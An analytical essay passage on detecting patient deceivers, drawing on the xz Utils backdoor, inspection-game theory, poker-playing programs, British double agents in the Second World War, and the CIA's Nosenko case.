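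### The slow logins that exposed a backdoor

An anomaly exposed a planned deception in xz Utils, a free data-compression package that many Linux systems use, although nobody had designed a test to catch it. According to CyberScoop, someone calling himself Jia Tan sent the project the first of many fixes in October 2021. The following March, the maintainer, Lasse Collin, began receiving complaints about his slow updates under two new names, apparently to get Jia Tan brought in as a maintainer. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) recounts that Collin described the project as an unpaid hobby and mentioned that Jia Tan "will have a bigger role in the future". By December 2022 Jia Tan was merging code on his own, which a co-maintainer could do without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

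A guardian watching Jia Tan's work during this period would have had little evidence against him. He wrote more than 500 patches for several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* mentions no known malicious content in the early ones. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) lists ways he established himself, including contributing steadily, reviewing code, arguing for more maintainers and taking over the management of the community, all of which a conscientious newcomer might do. In July 2023 he disabled a feature called ifunc in the builds that OSS-Fuzz, an outside service, used for automated testing. This looks damning now because the backdoor later used ifunc, but at the time it was one technical change among hundreds.

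Jia Tan released the first version with the backdoor, 5.6.0, on 24 February 2024, and a revised one, 5.6.1, on 9 March. The malicious code was hidden in supposed test files. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads part of xz, so the malicious code could get into that program. Russ Cox, a programmer at Google, explains in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) that the attacker could then send the machine hidden commands at the start of a login session.

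In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Andres Freund (2024) describes how he found the xz backdoor. He had noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power on machines running Debian's development version, and that a failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The backdoor slowed logins by searching through tables of program functions in memory, and it caused the Valgrind errors because the memory layout differed from the one it was written for. In version 5.6.1, Jia Tan had tried to remove the errors with changes presented as ordinary fixes.

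Freund noticed the anomaly and traced it to its cause without needing to work out Jia Tan's intentions. He recorded what the processor did with the backdoor active and inactive, found where the two runs diverged, and went through the code from there with a debugger. He first thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy, and he considered who was responsible only after finding the malicious code in the original project. He reasoned that Jia Tan was either directly involved or the victim of a serious break-in, and thought a break-in less likely because Jia Tan had been discussing the "fixes" on several mailing lists.

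Luck played a large part. Freund was using a version of Debian that already contained the new release, and the backdoor happened to be slow. He also wrote that "luckily" few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions, and those that had were mostly using them in pre-release software. But luck doesn't explain why Freund investigated, since plenty of people put up with a slow computer. He describes himself as "*not* a security researcher", but he knew how to measure where a program spends its time, and he could read what he found. He also had to get past some countermeasures. The backdoor stayed inactive when someone started the login program in the ordinary way from a terminal, and it could detect some debugging tools.

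This is good evidence that following up an anomaly can expose a patient, well-organised deceiver, but weak evidence of how often that happens, because a slightly faster backdoor might never have been discovered and studied.

### When there is nothing to notice

Searching for anomalies cannot expose a deceiver if everything the guardian can observe is exactly as likely to come from an honest party as from a deceiver. Each observation then multiplies the odds of deception by 1. If the odds that an employee is a spy start at 1 to 999, they are still 1 to 999 after 30 years of surveillance.

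Deeper reasoning doesn't help a guardian tell spies from loyal staff if its observations of both have the same distribution. Any guardian bases its verdict on what it has observed and what it already believed, perhaps with some randomness added, so it would accuse both at the same rate. This limit applies to intent modelling as much as to pattern detection.

There is a similar limit when the two kinds of behaviour are almost the same. Take every set of observations that might raise an alarm, and find the one with the biggest difference between its probability for a deceiver and its probability for an honest party. Statisticians call this difference the total variation distance. For any guardian:

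hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

If the distance is 10 percentage points, a guardian that accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can't catch more than 11% of deceivers.

People often miss this limit because they consider only how well the evidence fits their suspicion. In an example from Stech and Elsässer, analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and suspect a nuclear weapons programme, because they take the gas to be a by-product of uranium enrichment. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. If the country has so many pipelines that analysts would probably detect krypton anyway, the discovery is very weak evidence of a weapons programme. A government might even release the gas to make its neighbours think that it has one.

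Jones and Whaley's argument is compatible with this limit, because an imitation may differ from the real thing only where the guardian isn't looking. Software projects sign their releases with a secret key so that users can check where a release came from. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) points out that in the xz attack this check gave no grounds for rejecting the malicious release, which carried a genuine signature from a trusted maintainer. The signature could not distinguish that maintainer, Jia Tan, from an honest one, but his release made logins half a second slower. A guardian that has learned all it can from one kind of evidence should look for another kind, or run an experiment like the one with Midway's water supply, before it tries to reason harder about the evidence it has.

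### The departure that comes too late

A deceiver who behaves exactly like an honest person usually gains nothing by it. Alon and colleagues make this argument about their ultimatum game, where the receiver already has the best response to a genuine random sender. A deceiver that made the same offers as a random sender would earn the same money, so it has to make different offers at some point to profit from the disguise.

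Some deceivers are exceptions because they show the guardian no anomaly. The weak signaller in Ward and colleagues' war game defends just as a strong one would, and it benefits because the target leaves it alone, so it never has to behave differently. The target could notice the loss later if it learned that it had spared a weak opponent, but the opponent's moves alone would never reveal this. Other deceivers depart from honest behaviour only where the guardian can't see them. For example, a mole can do excellent work in the office and hand over documents in a park.

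A guardian that looks for departures from an agent's track record may notice a lie too late. If an agent is right nine times in ten and has sent 100 reports, one false report lowers his record from 90% to about 89%. An honest agent's record would vary by about three percentage points through luck alone, so a test based on the overall record would miss the lie. The longer he has been honest, the less a single lie changes the average. To catch him, the guardian would have to find something wrong with that particular report, and a careful deceiver will have made it plausible.

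Punishment stops working for the same reason. Grim trigger deters a deceiver because there are more rounds to come, so it can't deter one who plans to leave after the next move. This matters little in the ultimatum game, where every round is worth the same, but outside the game a deceiver can wait to betray its partner until the stakes are highest. Alon and colleagues raise the possibility of a partner who is generous until the end, like the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, and suggest that the mechanism should guard against last-minute betrayal. Their reward test already reacts to a partner who pays too much. But a guardian that treats unexpected kindness as a threat will drive away kind people, who are presumably more common than such deceivers.

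Whether a late anomaly is still useful depends on how long the deceiver needs to profit once he stops behaving honestly. Jia Tan could not exploit his release widely until Linux distributions adopted it, which takes time. Freund published his findings 34 days after the first malicious version came out, while most systems were still running older ones. But a cashier who walks out with the day's takings after ten honest years needs only a few minutes, so the money will be gone by the time everyone notices the anomaly.

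## The case for rules and random checks that hold against any plan

A shop owner can limit what a dishonest cashier takes by emptying the till every two hours. Even if the cashier has spent ten years earning her trust, he will find at most two hours' takings when he robs her. She doesn't need to understand his motives or notice any change in his behaviour. The third camp in the dispute generalises from rules like this one. If a guardian can choose a policy that makes every plan unprofitable, it doesn't have to find out which plan the deceiver has.

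### Minimax play

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each action with probability one third breaks even on average against anyone. An opponent who can handle ten layers of "I think that you think" does no better than one who always plays rock, because the choices contain no pattern to work out. This is an example of minimax play, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case result. The shallow player in Alon's zero-sum game switches to the same kind of policy when it detects a deeper opponent.

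Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that this protection is available in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In these games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side.

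The drawback is that random play only breaks even, even against someone who always plays rock. An attentive player would switch to paper and win every round until the opponent switched to scissors. A deceiver could exploit this by playing rock for months at low stakes, then switching to scissors for one high-stakes round. Minimax players give up the gains from reading their opponents, and in return their opponents can't mislead them in this way.

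### Inspection games

Game theorists began applying this reasoning to arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee is keeping to a legal obligation that he may want to violate. The inspector looks for a scheme that ideally makes legal behaviour the inspectee's best choice. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) lists other uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, and treats the problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Unlike in an ordinary test, the violator chooses his plan with the test in mind.

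Suppose a violator gains 1 if nobody detects him and loses 9 if the inspector catches him. If the chance of catching him is q, his average result is:

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q

At q = 10% the profit disappears, and above that he loses on average. If an inspection finds a violation half the time, the inspector has to inspect 20% of cases to reach 10%. She has to choose them at random, since a violator who could predict her choices would commit his violations in the other 80%.

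She then has to stick to her policy. If she believes that everyone is behaving, she will be tempted to save resources by not inspecting, and once she stops, the inspectee again gains by violating. If she cannot commit to her policy, then in equilibrium she inspects some of the time and the inspectee violates some of the time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on Michael Maschler's 1966 solution, in which the inspector announces her inspection rate and lets a roulette wheel, or another device that outsiders can verify, decide when to inspect. If the rate is slightly above the break-even point, the inspectee does best to behave. Unlike a list of warning signs, which becomes less useful once the deceiver has read it, the inspection rate deters him only if he knows about it.

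Melvin Dresher's original game is harder for the inspector because she has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the inspectee can count them. In an example with 12 months and one inspection, the gains and losses are the same as before, and an inspection always finds a violation in progress. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should give each of the first 11 months a 1 in 21 chance of an inspection and December a 10 in 21 chance. December gets more because an inspection in March leaves the next nine months unguarded. Even so, someone planning a single violation gains 0.52 on average. With two inspections he gains 0.22, and with three, 0.07. If the inspector commits to her schedule, the inspectee behaves while she has inspections left and violates once she has run out.

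An inspector who instead decides at random each month, with a 10% chance of inspecting, never runs out of inspections. She makes only 1.2 a year on average and leaves the violator no profit. But she can't fix her budget in advance, because about one year in nine will require three or more inspections. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify such a frequency.

Von Stengel's main result gives a condition under which a guardian does not need to know the plan. He proves that the inspector's best schedule is the same whether the inspectee intends one violation or many, provided that the penalty for each violation is the same multiple of what the violator would gain from it. Under this condition, the inspector also does not need to know whether the inspectee has already got away with any violations. Von Stengel also proves that the schedule does depend on the plan if the condition fails.

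The condition is hard to meet when the last step of a plan is worth far more than the others. Von Stengel mentions someone stealing nuclear material in instalments, where the final theft completes a bomb. If an early theft is worth 1 and the penalty is 9, a 10% chance of catching the thief is enough to deter it. If the final theft is worth 81 and the penalty is still 9, the chance has to be 90%. The inspector must then either know how far the thief has got or guard every shipment as though it were the last one the thief needs.

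### Where the deceiver's skill comes back in

The 20% inspection rate assumed that an inspection finds a violation half the time. A violator who plans carefully may be able to lower that chance. If he lowers it to 5%, inspecting every case catches him only 5% of the time, and he still profits.

| Chance that an inspection finds the violation | Cases inspected | Chance of catching the violator | Violator's average result |
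|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% | +0.5 |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | −0.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | +0.9 |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | +0.5 |

Volkswagen's engineers did something like this when they installed software that made diesel cars appear cleaner in official emissions tests than they were. Running the same test on more cars would not have exposed the software.

In the security service with 100 indicators, the analyst who knew which indicator the spy's plan would move caught 91% of spies, while the analyst who had to watch them all caught about 42%. To have a 10% chance of catching a given spy, the first analyst has to check 11% of staff and the second 24%. So in this case the service can make up for not knowing which indicator to watch by checking about twice as many people. But if the spy's plan moves none of the indicators, even checking everyone catches him only 5% of the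 time.

The inspector can still make violating unprofitable in other ways. If she inspects everything and catches 5% of violators, a penalty above 19 would deter them. A rule that cut the prize below 0.47, like the shop owner's rule about the till, would also deter them. Or she could look for an inspection that the violator can't prepare for, though she would have to think about how he might prepare in order to find one.

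### Poker and Stratego

Poker tests whether a player can withstand expert deceivers without reading their intentions. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bluffs by betting $100. He wins $100 if his opponent folds and loses $100 if she calls the bet and sees his cards. If she calls half the time, his bluffs earn nothing on average, however convincing he is.

Finding the right frequencies for a whole game is much harder. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, a program that approximated an equilibrium by playing against itself. It tracked how much better or worse it would have done with each alternative action, and gradually chose the better ones more often. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker, and won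 by about 15 big blinds (one of the game's compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands.

Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' mistakes. It recorded the sizes of their bets, and each night it calculated responses to some common ones it had not prepared for. This improved its play against everyone and required no theory of why the professionals were betting those amounts.

Pluribus, the poker program Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, played the six-player game with a strategy that did not adapt to its opponents. Before each decision after the first betting round, it worked out how it would play every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would reveal as little as possible about its actual hand. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

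Researchers have since extended this approach to games with far more hidden information. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, while a player in the board game Stratego secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a match between the program Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had 20 games over three weeks to look for weaknesses. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar success in a real-time strategy game with hidden information, where the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

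These programs still use some model of the opponent. Ataraxos has a neural network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. The researchers trained it on games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it treats every opponent's moves as though Ataraxos had made them. The programs also faced enormous numbers of clever replies during training. These results show that a player can beat expert bluffers without diagnosing each one, but finding the policy beforehand took a great deal of strategic reasoning.

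The game-playing programs also never faced the problem that Volkswagen's software created for regulators, because checks in these games always reveal the truth. When a poker player calls the final bet, the bluffer has to show his cards or concede, and planning can't change his cards. When two Stratego pieces fight, both players see what they are. The programs' victories are therefore weak evidence about guardians whose checks a deceiver can fool.

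### Moves and payoffs that the guardian has missed

A minimax policy protects a guardian only within the game it has modelled. Libratus had a mild version of this problem, because Brown and Sandholm had simplified poker by leaving out most bet sizes. In small test games, calculating a new response to a bet left out of the model made the program less than a tenth as vulnerable to a worst-case opponent as treating the bet like the nearest one in the model. But that calculation was possible because the rules of poker specify every legal bet and what follows from it. Sokota and colleagues likewise expect their methods to be practical where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

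Nobody can list every move a spy or an embezzler might make, and some of those moves are attacks on the inspection itself. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a model of Maschler's in which the violator can escape exposure by making a side payment. Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor in xz Utils, got an outside testing service to stop using a feature that the backdoor later relied on. Even an inspector with a perfectly calculated testing schedule would then have been running tests that left out that feature.

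A capable deceiver may also find moves that experts have overlooked. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unexpected strategies found by learning systems, includes Libratus's aggressive "overbets", which were not part of top-level poker at the time. Libratus was defending against bluffers here, but a deceiver could make the same kind of discovery.

The guardian also has to know what the deceiver stands to gain. If the inspector thinks a violation is worth 1 to the violator but it is really worth 4, she has to catch 31% of violators instead of 10%. Estimating this gain is a limited form of intent modelling, because she has to know how much the violator wants something but not how he plans to get it.

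### More players and shared interests

The guarantee that an equilibrium player can't lose on average applies only to two players with opposed interests. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show what goes wrong with more players. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every equally spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each calculate a different equilibrium and take their own place in it, they will probably be unevenly spaced, and some would have done better at another point.

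Pluribus won at six-player poker, but Brown and Sandholm present this as an experimental result without a theoretical guarantee. Its opponents were also each playing for themselves. If deceivers cooperate, one could commit a minor violation to keep the inspector busy while another commits a serious one.

A guardian and the people it watches also usually share some interests. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter that questions the use of zero-sum models for inspections, points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms and that most inspectees behave legally. If an agency ignores this and punishes everyone it flags, then when spies are as rare as in the polygraph example, it deters them mostly by punishing innocent people. Successful deterrence raises the proportion of innocent people among those punished, because fewer people spy while the false alarms continue. If the agency investigates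 before it punishes anyone, it again has to explain what the suspect was doing.

### People who don't fear being caught

Deterrence depends on what the violator believes and cares about. If he thinks the chance of being caught is 5% when it is really 20%, he will go ahead, even though he will lose 1 on average. Someone who doesn't mind the penalty, perhaps because he is about to flee the country, gains 1 − q on average, which is positive unless the inspector is certain to catch him.

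Von Stengel's model includes a version of this in which catching the violator ends the game but brings him no further penalty. With one inspection in 12 months, the inspector's best strategy is to choose the month at random, and a single violation succeeds 11 times out of 12. Random checks stop such a person only if they catch him in time. A guardian who wants to stop 90% of violations therefore needs a 90% chance of catching each one, whereas a 10% chance would have been enough to deter someone who feared the penalty. The shop owner's rule holds up better because it limits the till to two hours' takings whether or not the thief fears prison.

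## Did double agents leave traces, and were the traces noticed?

Britain's double agents in the Second World War offer a historical test of these arguments, because the British could read messages in which German officers passed on and judged the agents' reports. The Germans may have trusted the agents because they left no traces to notice. They may have noticed oddities but not reasoned deeply enough to see a British plan behind them. Or they may have been able to work out the plan, but had reasons to prefer another explanation.

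### How the British built trust

Masterman, an Oxford historian who worked on the double-cross system for more than four years, wrote *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972) as a secret report in 1945. He claims that for most of the war the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system" in their country.

More than 25 German agents landed in Britain between September and November 1940, most by parachute or small boat. The Germans had based the agents' identity papers on information from Snow, an agent the British already controlled, so the papers helped to give them away. The British could use few captured spies as double agents, because they had to catch each one before he had contacted Germany, keep his arrest quiet, understand his code and persuade him that cooperating would save his life.

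One prisoner, codenamed Summer, told his interrogators about a friend who was due to follow him, partly in return for a promise to spare the friend's life. The friend became the double agent Tate, who exchanged radio messages with Hamburg from October 1940 until the day before the city fell in May 1945, and received the Iron Cross for it. Summer half-strangled a guard and rode off on a motorcycle, but it broke down. After that, every double agent had a case officer who watched his moods and knew every detail of his story.

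A committee met weekly from January 1941 to decide which true information the agents could send. Masterman's rule was that an agent needed a long record of true reports before sending a lie. The agents also did much of what they claimed to be doing. If the Germans asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went to look at them, as cautiously as a real spy would, so the local details were right.

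The British could often find out whether the Germans believed their double agents, whereas most deceivers have to guess. Decrypted messages showed that the Abwehr, German military intelligence, was passing the agents' reports to Berlin and that Berlin believed them. The code the Germans gave Snow helped the British break this traffic. The British also studied the questions the Germans asked and the money they paid, about £85,000 in all. For D-Day, the British gave the most important lies to the agents the Germans trusted most. Because the British could read the Germans' conclusions and adjust the deception, they needed less theory of mind than the deceiver in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game, which had to simulate its victim's reasoning.

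The double agent Garbo's network of invented informants needed constant maintenance. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, his imaginary informant in Liverpool would have seen too much. The British therefore pretended that he had died of an illness and put a death notice in the *Liverpool Daily Post*. The Germans sent their sympathy to the widow.

Garbo's false message of 9 June 1944 relied on months of preparation. He and a few others had reported a partly imaginary American army group in south-east England, and dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic supported their reports. In the message, he claimed that there had been 75 divisions in Britain on D-Day, when the true number was about 50, and that no division from this army group was fighting in Normandy.

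The Germans could check some of the agents' reports. As real divisions reached France, prisoners confirmed what the agents had said about them, which made the Germans more confident in the reports about divisions they couldn't check. But the British had arranged for the checkable reports to be true, so they were not a fair sample of all the reports.

### The traces

Despite this care, the agents left many traces. While Garbo was still in Lisbon pretending to be in England, he didn't know how to convert pence into shillings, so the expense accounts he sent in for his informants were strange. His later radio traffic was so heavy that Coldspur, a history blog, asks why the British allowed it, since any respectable interception service should have located the transmitter. In late 1943 Germany took back a group of internees. MI5 concluded that they had almost certainly brought news of one double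 agent, and probably of Tate too, but it saw no serious consequences.

Another agent, Bronx, made a prediction that the Germans could check. She wrote to them in secret ink, and they gave her a code for urgent warnings. She would telegraph her bank in Lisbon for money for her dentist, with the sum indicating where the Allies would land. On 15 May 1944 she asked for £50, which meant a landing in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. The Allies landed in Normandy instead. In March 1945 the Germans wrote to ask for another warning and enclosed a new list of sums, from £30 for the south of Sweden to £100 for a combined sea and parachute assault on Germany.

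This was less negligent than it looks, because a wrong prediction was only weak evidence against an agent. The British used their agents several times to threaten an invasion of Norway, and each time expected to lose the agents when nobody invaded, but they rarely did. According to Masterman, the Germans supposed that the agent had exaggerated, that the Allies had changed their plans or, most likely of all, that dummy landing craft had fooled him. These explanations were sensible. Dummies would have fooled an honest spy too, so a false warning should hardly have changed the odds that the agent was a double.

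Other checks tested an agent's identity rather than his loyalty. The Germans asked one agent how to divide his late grandmother's estate, and Masterman admits that the case would have collapsed if the man had not been helping the British willingly. German radio operators might also recognise an agent's style of sending Morse. Both checks are good ways to detect an impostor, but they can't detect a real agent who is cooperating with the other side. The signature on the malicious xz release had the same weakness, because it could confirm who had signed the release but not whether that person was honest.

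### The agent the British wanted to expose

In one case the British planted the anomalies themselves. Scruffy was a Belgian seaman who arrived in September 1941 with a secret ink and an address in Lisbon. The British pretended that he was working on a coastal ship, had somebody else impersonate him, and filled his reports with blatant mistakes. They hoped the Germans would realise that he was under British control and conclude that the British were bad at running double agents, which would make their better-run agents look genuine. But the Germans still thought Scruffy was reliable, and the British had to drop the case.

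The plan depended on the Germans thinking about what the British were trying to do to them, and they didn't. Evidently, a deception can fail because the deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim. The failure did the British little harm, since an enemy who trusted even Scruffy was unlikely to suspect Tate.

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, cites this episode as perhaps the most extreme example of people explaining away evidence against what they believe. It shows that an agent can survive glaring anomalies, but it's less clear that any German officer noticed them and explained them away. Masterman concedes that a mistake looked damning to the British partly because they had all the facts. Heuer similarly says that deceivers tend to overestimate how clear their messages are because they know what to look for. The Germans may not have read reports from a minor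 informant on a coastal ship carefully.

### Two countries playing the same trick

The Germans knew how to run a captured agent because they were doing it themselves in the occupied Netherlands. In March 1942 they arrested Huub Lauwers, a radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that supported resistance movements. He transmitted to London under German control but left out his security check, a deliberate error that he was supposed to include in his messages to show that he was free. SOE still sent more agents by parachute, and the Germans captured them when they landed. The Germans called the operation Englandspiel, or "the England game". By the time it ended in 1944, they had captured more than 50 agents, most of whom they killed.

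A security check is a very simple form of pattern detection. Unlike an operator's Morse style, it tests whether he is free, but careless operators forget it. Suppose that one operator in ten has been captured, that 80% of captured operators leave out the check, and that 10% of free operators leave it out through carelessness. A missing check then raises the odds of capture from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. If the careless operators forget it every time, a second or third message without a check adds no evidence.

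On those figures, London could not be sure that Lauwers was a prisoner. But a 47% chance that he was one is far too high to send more agents to meet him without checking first, for instance by asking him a question that a free man would answer differently.

The Germans may have taken such a warning more seriously. A Belgian doctor codenamed Weasel began writing to them under British control in 1942 but never received a reply. The British suspected he had slipped a secret signal into his letters.

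The Englandspiel is hard to reconcile with the view that these deceptions succeeded because the victims couldn't reason deeply enough. Britain and Germany were each using captured agents to fool the other, so each had officers who understood the trick. But different officers read the suspect messages, and they didn't apply that understanding. In Britain, MI5 ran the double agents, while SOE ignored the missing security checks. The Abwehr likewise had separate departments for espionage and counter-espionage.

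Experience alone doesn't seem to protect against deception. Bruce (2020) quotes Cynthia Grabo, an American specialist in warning of attacks, who wrote that the most expert "on occasion may be as vulnerable as the novice". The CIA had studied deception for decades when Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected in 1987 and revealed that nearly all the agency's agents in Cuba were working for the Cuban government. Markus Wolf, the former head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, made a similar claim about the CIA's agents in his country, though he had an obvious motive to boast.

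In the Cuban case, the CIA learned the truth from somebody who already knew it. In 1944 the British feared that the Germans would do the same. Artist, an Abwehr officer who was secretly helping the British, knew that they controlled the agent Tricycle. In May the Germans tricked Artist into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany, so the British had to close down Tricycle's network a month before D-Day. The landings took place before the Germans found out what Artist knew.

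German officers who deserted to the British could do just as much damage. A deserter could name Garbo as a German spy, and if Garbo remained free and kept reporting, the Germans would realise that the British controlled him. That inference takes very little depth of reasoning once you know what the deserter knew.

### What German case officers stood to gain

Masterman attributes the Germans' trust more to careers than to intelligence. Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run an agent, and his prestige, and presumably his income, depended on how good that agent seemed. When Berlin doubted an agent, the officer who ran him would go to almost any length to defend the agent. He also passed on the agent's reports, often without examining them closely and sometimes without saying which agent they came from. Officials in Berlin had less reason to protect the agent, but they rarely knew enough about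 the case to spot a contradiction.

A made-up example shows why better detection might not have helped. Suppose that denouncing his best agent would certainly cost an officer 10 points of standing. If he keeps quiet and somebody later proves that the agent was false, he loses 30, but the chance of that is only 20% even if the agent is false. An officer who is 70% sure that the agent is false can expect keeping quiet to cost him:

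0.7 × 0.2 × 30 = 4.2

This is less than 10, so he keeps quiet. Even if he were certain, the expected loss would rise only to 6, so perfect insight into the enemy's plan would still give him no personal reason to report it.

If careers mattered this much, the Germans should have been more suspicious of agents whom none of them had discovered, and to some extent they were. The British several times sent apparently ideal candidates to neutral countries, such as an Englishman with German relatives and a grudge against his own government, but the Germans almost never recruited them. Meanwhile, the Germans kept using much weaker agents they had found themselves.

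This evidence is suggestive, but there are other explanations. For instance, it is reasonable to distrust a stranger who turns up and seems perfect. Garbo is also a large exception, because he approached the Germans himself and they accepted him.

The Germans' interest in their agents didn't make them believe everything. In October 1941 they stopped answering two Norwegian agents, Mutt and Jeff, for more than a month, probably because they had lost confidence in them. The British restored that confidence by staging an act of sabotage at Wealdstone, near London. Masterman says that British case officers could also become obsessed with their own agents and reluctant to sacrifice them for the general good.

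### Deceptions that confirm what the victim believes

Heuer offers a psychological explanation that would apply even to an officer with nothing to gain. People form impressions quickly and change them slowly, so it is much easier to strengthen a victim's existing belief than to change it. Heuer argues that deceptions that reinforce existing beliefs seldom fail, even when information leaks, because the victim explains away whatever doesn't fit.

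This problem is worse in intelligence work because evidence arrives in small pieces. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, American analysts hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and didn't consider what they all meant together. Each piece can look like a minor exception even when the evidence as a whole should change an analyst's mind.

False impressions can also persist after the evidence for them is discredited. In an experiment Heuer describes, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Researchers told some that they were good at it and others that they were bad, but assigned these verdicts at random. Even after the researchers explained this, participants tended to keep believing what they had first heard about their ability. Heuer infers that a double agent's reports may continue to influence an intelligence service after it discovers his deception.

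Heuer takes his historical evidence from Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), which studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where somebody tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the victim already believed. There was some warning in every case.

These figures support the claim that traces exist and that victims usually fail to act on them. They are weaker evidence that a deception's success depends on the victim's expectations. If both percentages describe the same set of cases, at least 57% of the deceptions that went against expectations still succeeded. That minimum assumes that every failure was among them. The 91% is probably too high, because historians tend to write about surprises that worked, and a deception that the victim ignored may not have left a record.

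Whaley also found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. Five sets of plans were fake and five were genuine. The victims accepted all five fakes and rejected four of the five genuine plans, so they were right once in ten cases. Someone guessing by coin toss would do that badly only about one time in a hundred. Ten cases that a historian happened to find don't give a reliable error rate. But the pattern makes sense, because a forger designs a plan to be believed, while a general has no reason to make his real plan look plausible to the enemy. The victims who rejected genuine plans presumably noticed something odd and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

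This is also why Heuer doubts that telling analysts to be more alert will help much. An alert analyst trusts all his evidence less, so he relies more on what he already believes, which the deceiver may be exploiting. If he decides that some of the evidence is fake, he will probably pick the part that doesn't fit. Heuer compares him to someone in a magician's audience, whose close attention makes it easier for the magician to direct where he looks.

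Alertness to deception also produces false alarms. When Egypt's President Sadat announced in November 1977 that he would visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence judged that the announcement was most likely cover for preparing an attack. An analyst who suspects deception can make almost any fact fit that theory, because a deceiver would also offer an innocent explanation.

Heuer proposes instead that analysts write down several explanations and ask how strongly each piece of evidence favours one over another. By that test, a missing security check would count for much more than a year of accurate reports.

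He also suggests a separate staff to argue that the enemy is practising deception. Such a staff would at least have no agent of its own to defend, but it would need lasting support. Bruce writes that American efforts against foreign deception have risen and fallen since the Second World War, with few champions, uncertain resources, and high points under only two directors of central intelligence.

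## Does reasoning about the enemy's plan help? The Nosenko case

The CIA had already employed people to do what Heuer's proposed staff would do. James Angleton ran its counterintelligence staff for two decades, until the end of 1974, and spent much of that time working out what the Soviet security service, the KGB, wanted the Americans to believe. The main test of this approach was the case of Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. Nosenko was probably genuine, which would mean that some of the CIA's most experienced officers inferred a Soviet plan that didn't exist.

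Nosenko contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962. Tennent Bagley, who met him there, at first believed him, then changed his mind after comparing his story with that of Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected a few months earlier. Nosenko himself defected in early 1964. He said he had reviewed the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before he shot President Kennedy, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. The KGB would have wanted the Americans to hear this whether or not it was true.

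That spring the CIA locked Nosenko up and began interrogating him as a suspected plant. It confined him for more than three years, and he never confessed to being one. Bruce Solie of the CIA's Office of Security then went through his story again in friendlier interviews, and in 1968 the agency accepted him as genuine.

Heuer examined the case in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, which appeared in the CIA's internal journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, in autumn 1987. The Washington Times (2007) ranks it among the best published rebuttals of Bagley. Heuer describes five ways of judging whether a source is false:

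- asking whether the enemy has a motive to deceive
- looking for anomalies and inconsistencies
- comparing the source with one already known to be reliable, which he calls a litmus test
- adding up what the deception would cost the enemy, which he calls cost accounting
- making predictions and checking them

Nosenko's accusers relied mainly on motive, anomalies and the litmus test, while the officers who cleared him relied on cost accounting.

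### The master plot

An officer who starts from motive asks what the enemy would gain from a deception and whether they could carry it out. The KGB was clearly capable of this in the early 1960s. Kim Philby had run British intelligence's section for countering Soviet spies and then served as its liaison officer in Washington, all while working as a Soviet agent. Heinz Felfe, who held a similar job in West German intelligence, was also working for the KGB, which gave him real successes to advance his career. Michał Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer, supplied the information that exposed Felfe and also reported that the KGB had a source inside the CIA.

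Angleton and others combined these facts into what Heuer calls the master plot theory. They believed the KGB had a well-placed mole in the CIA and was sending false defectors and double agents to protect him. In this theory, the mole could also tell the KGB how the Americans were reacting, much as the British had learned from decrypted messages what the Germans thought of the double agent Garbo.

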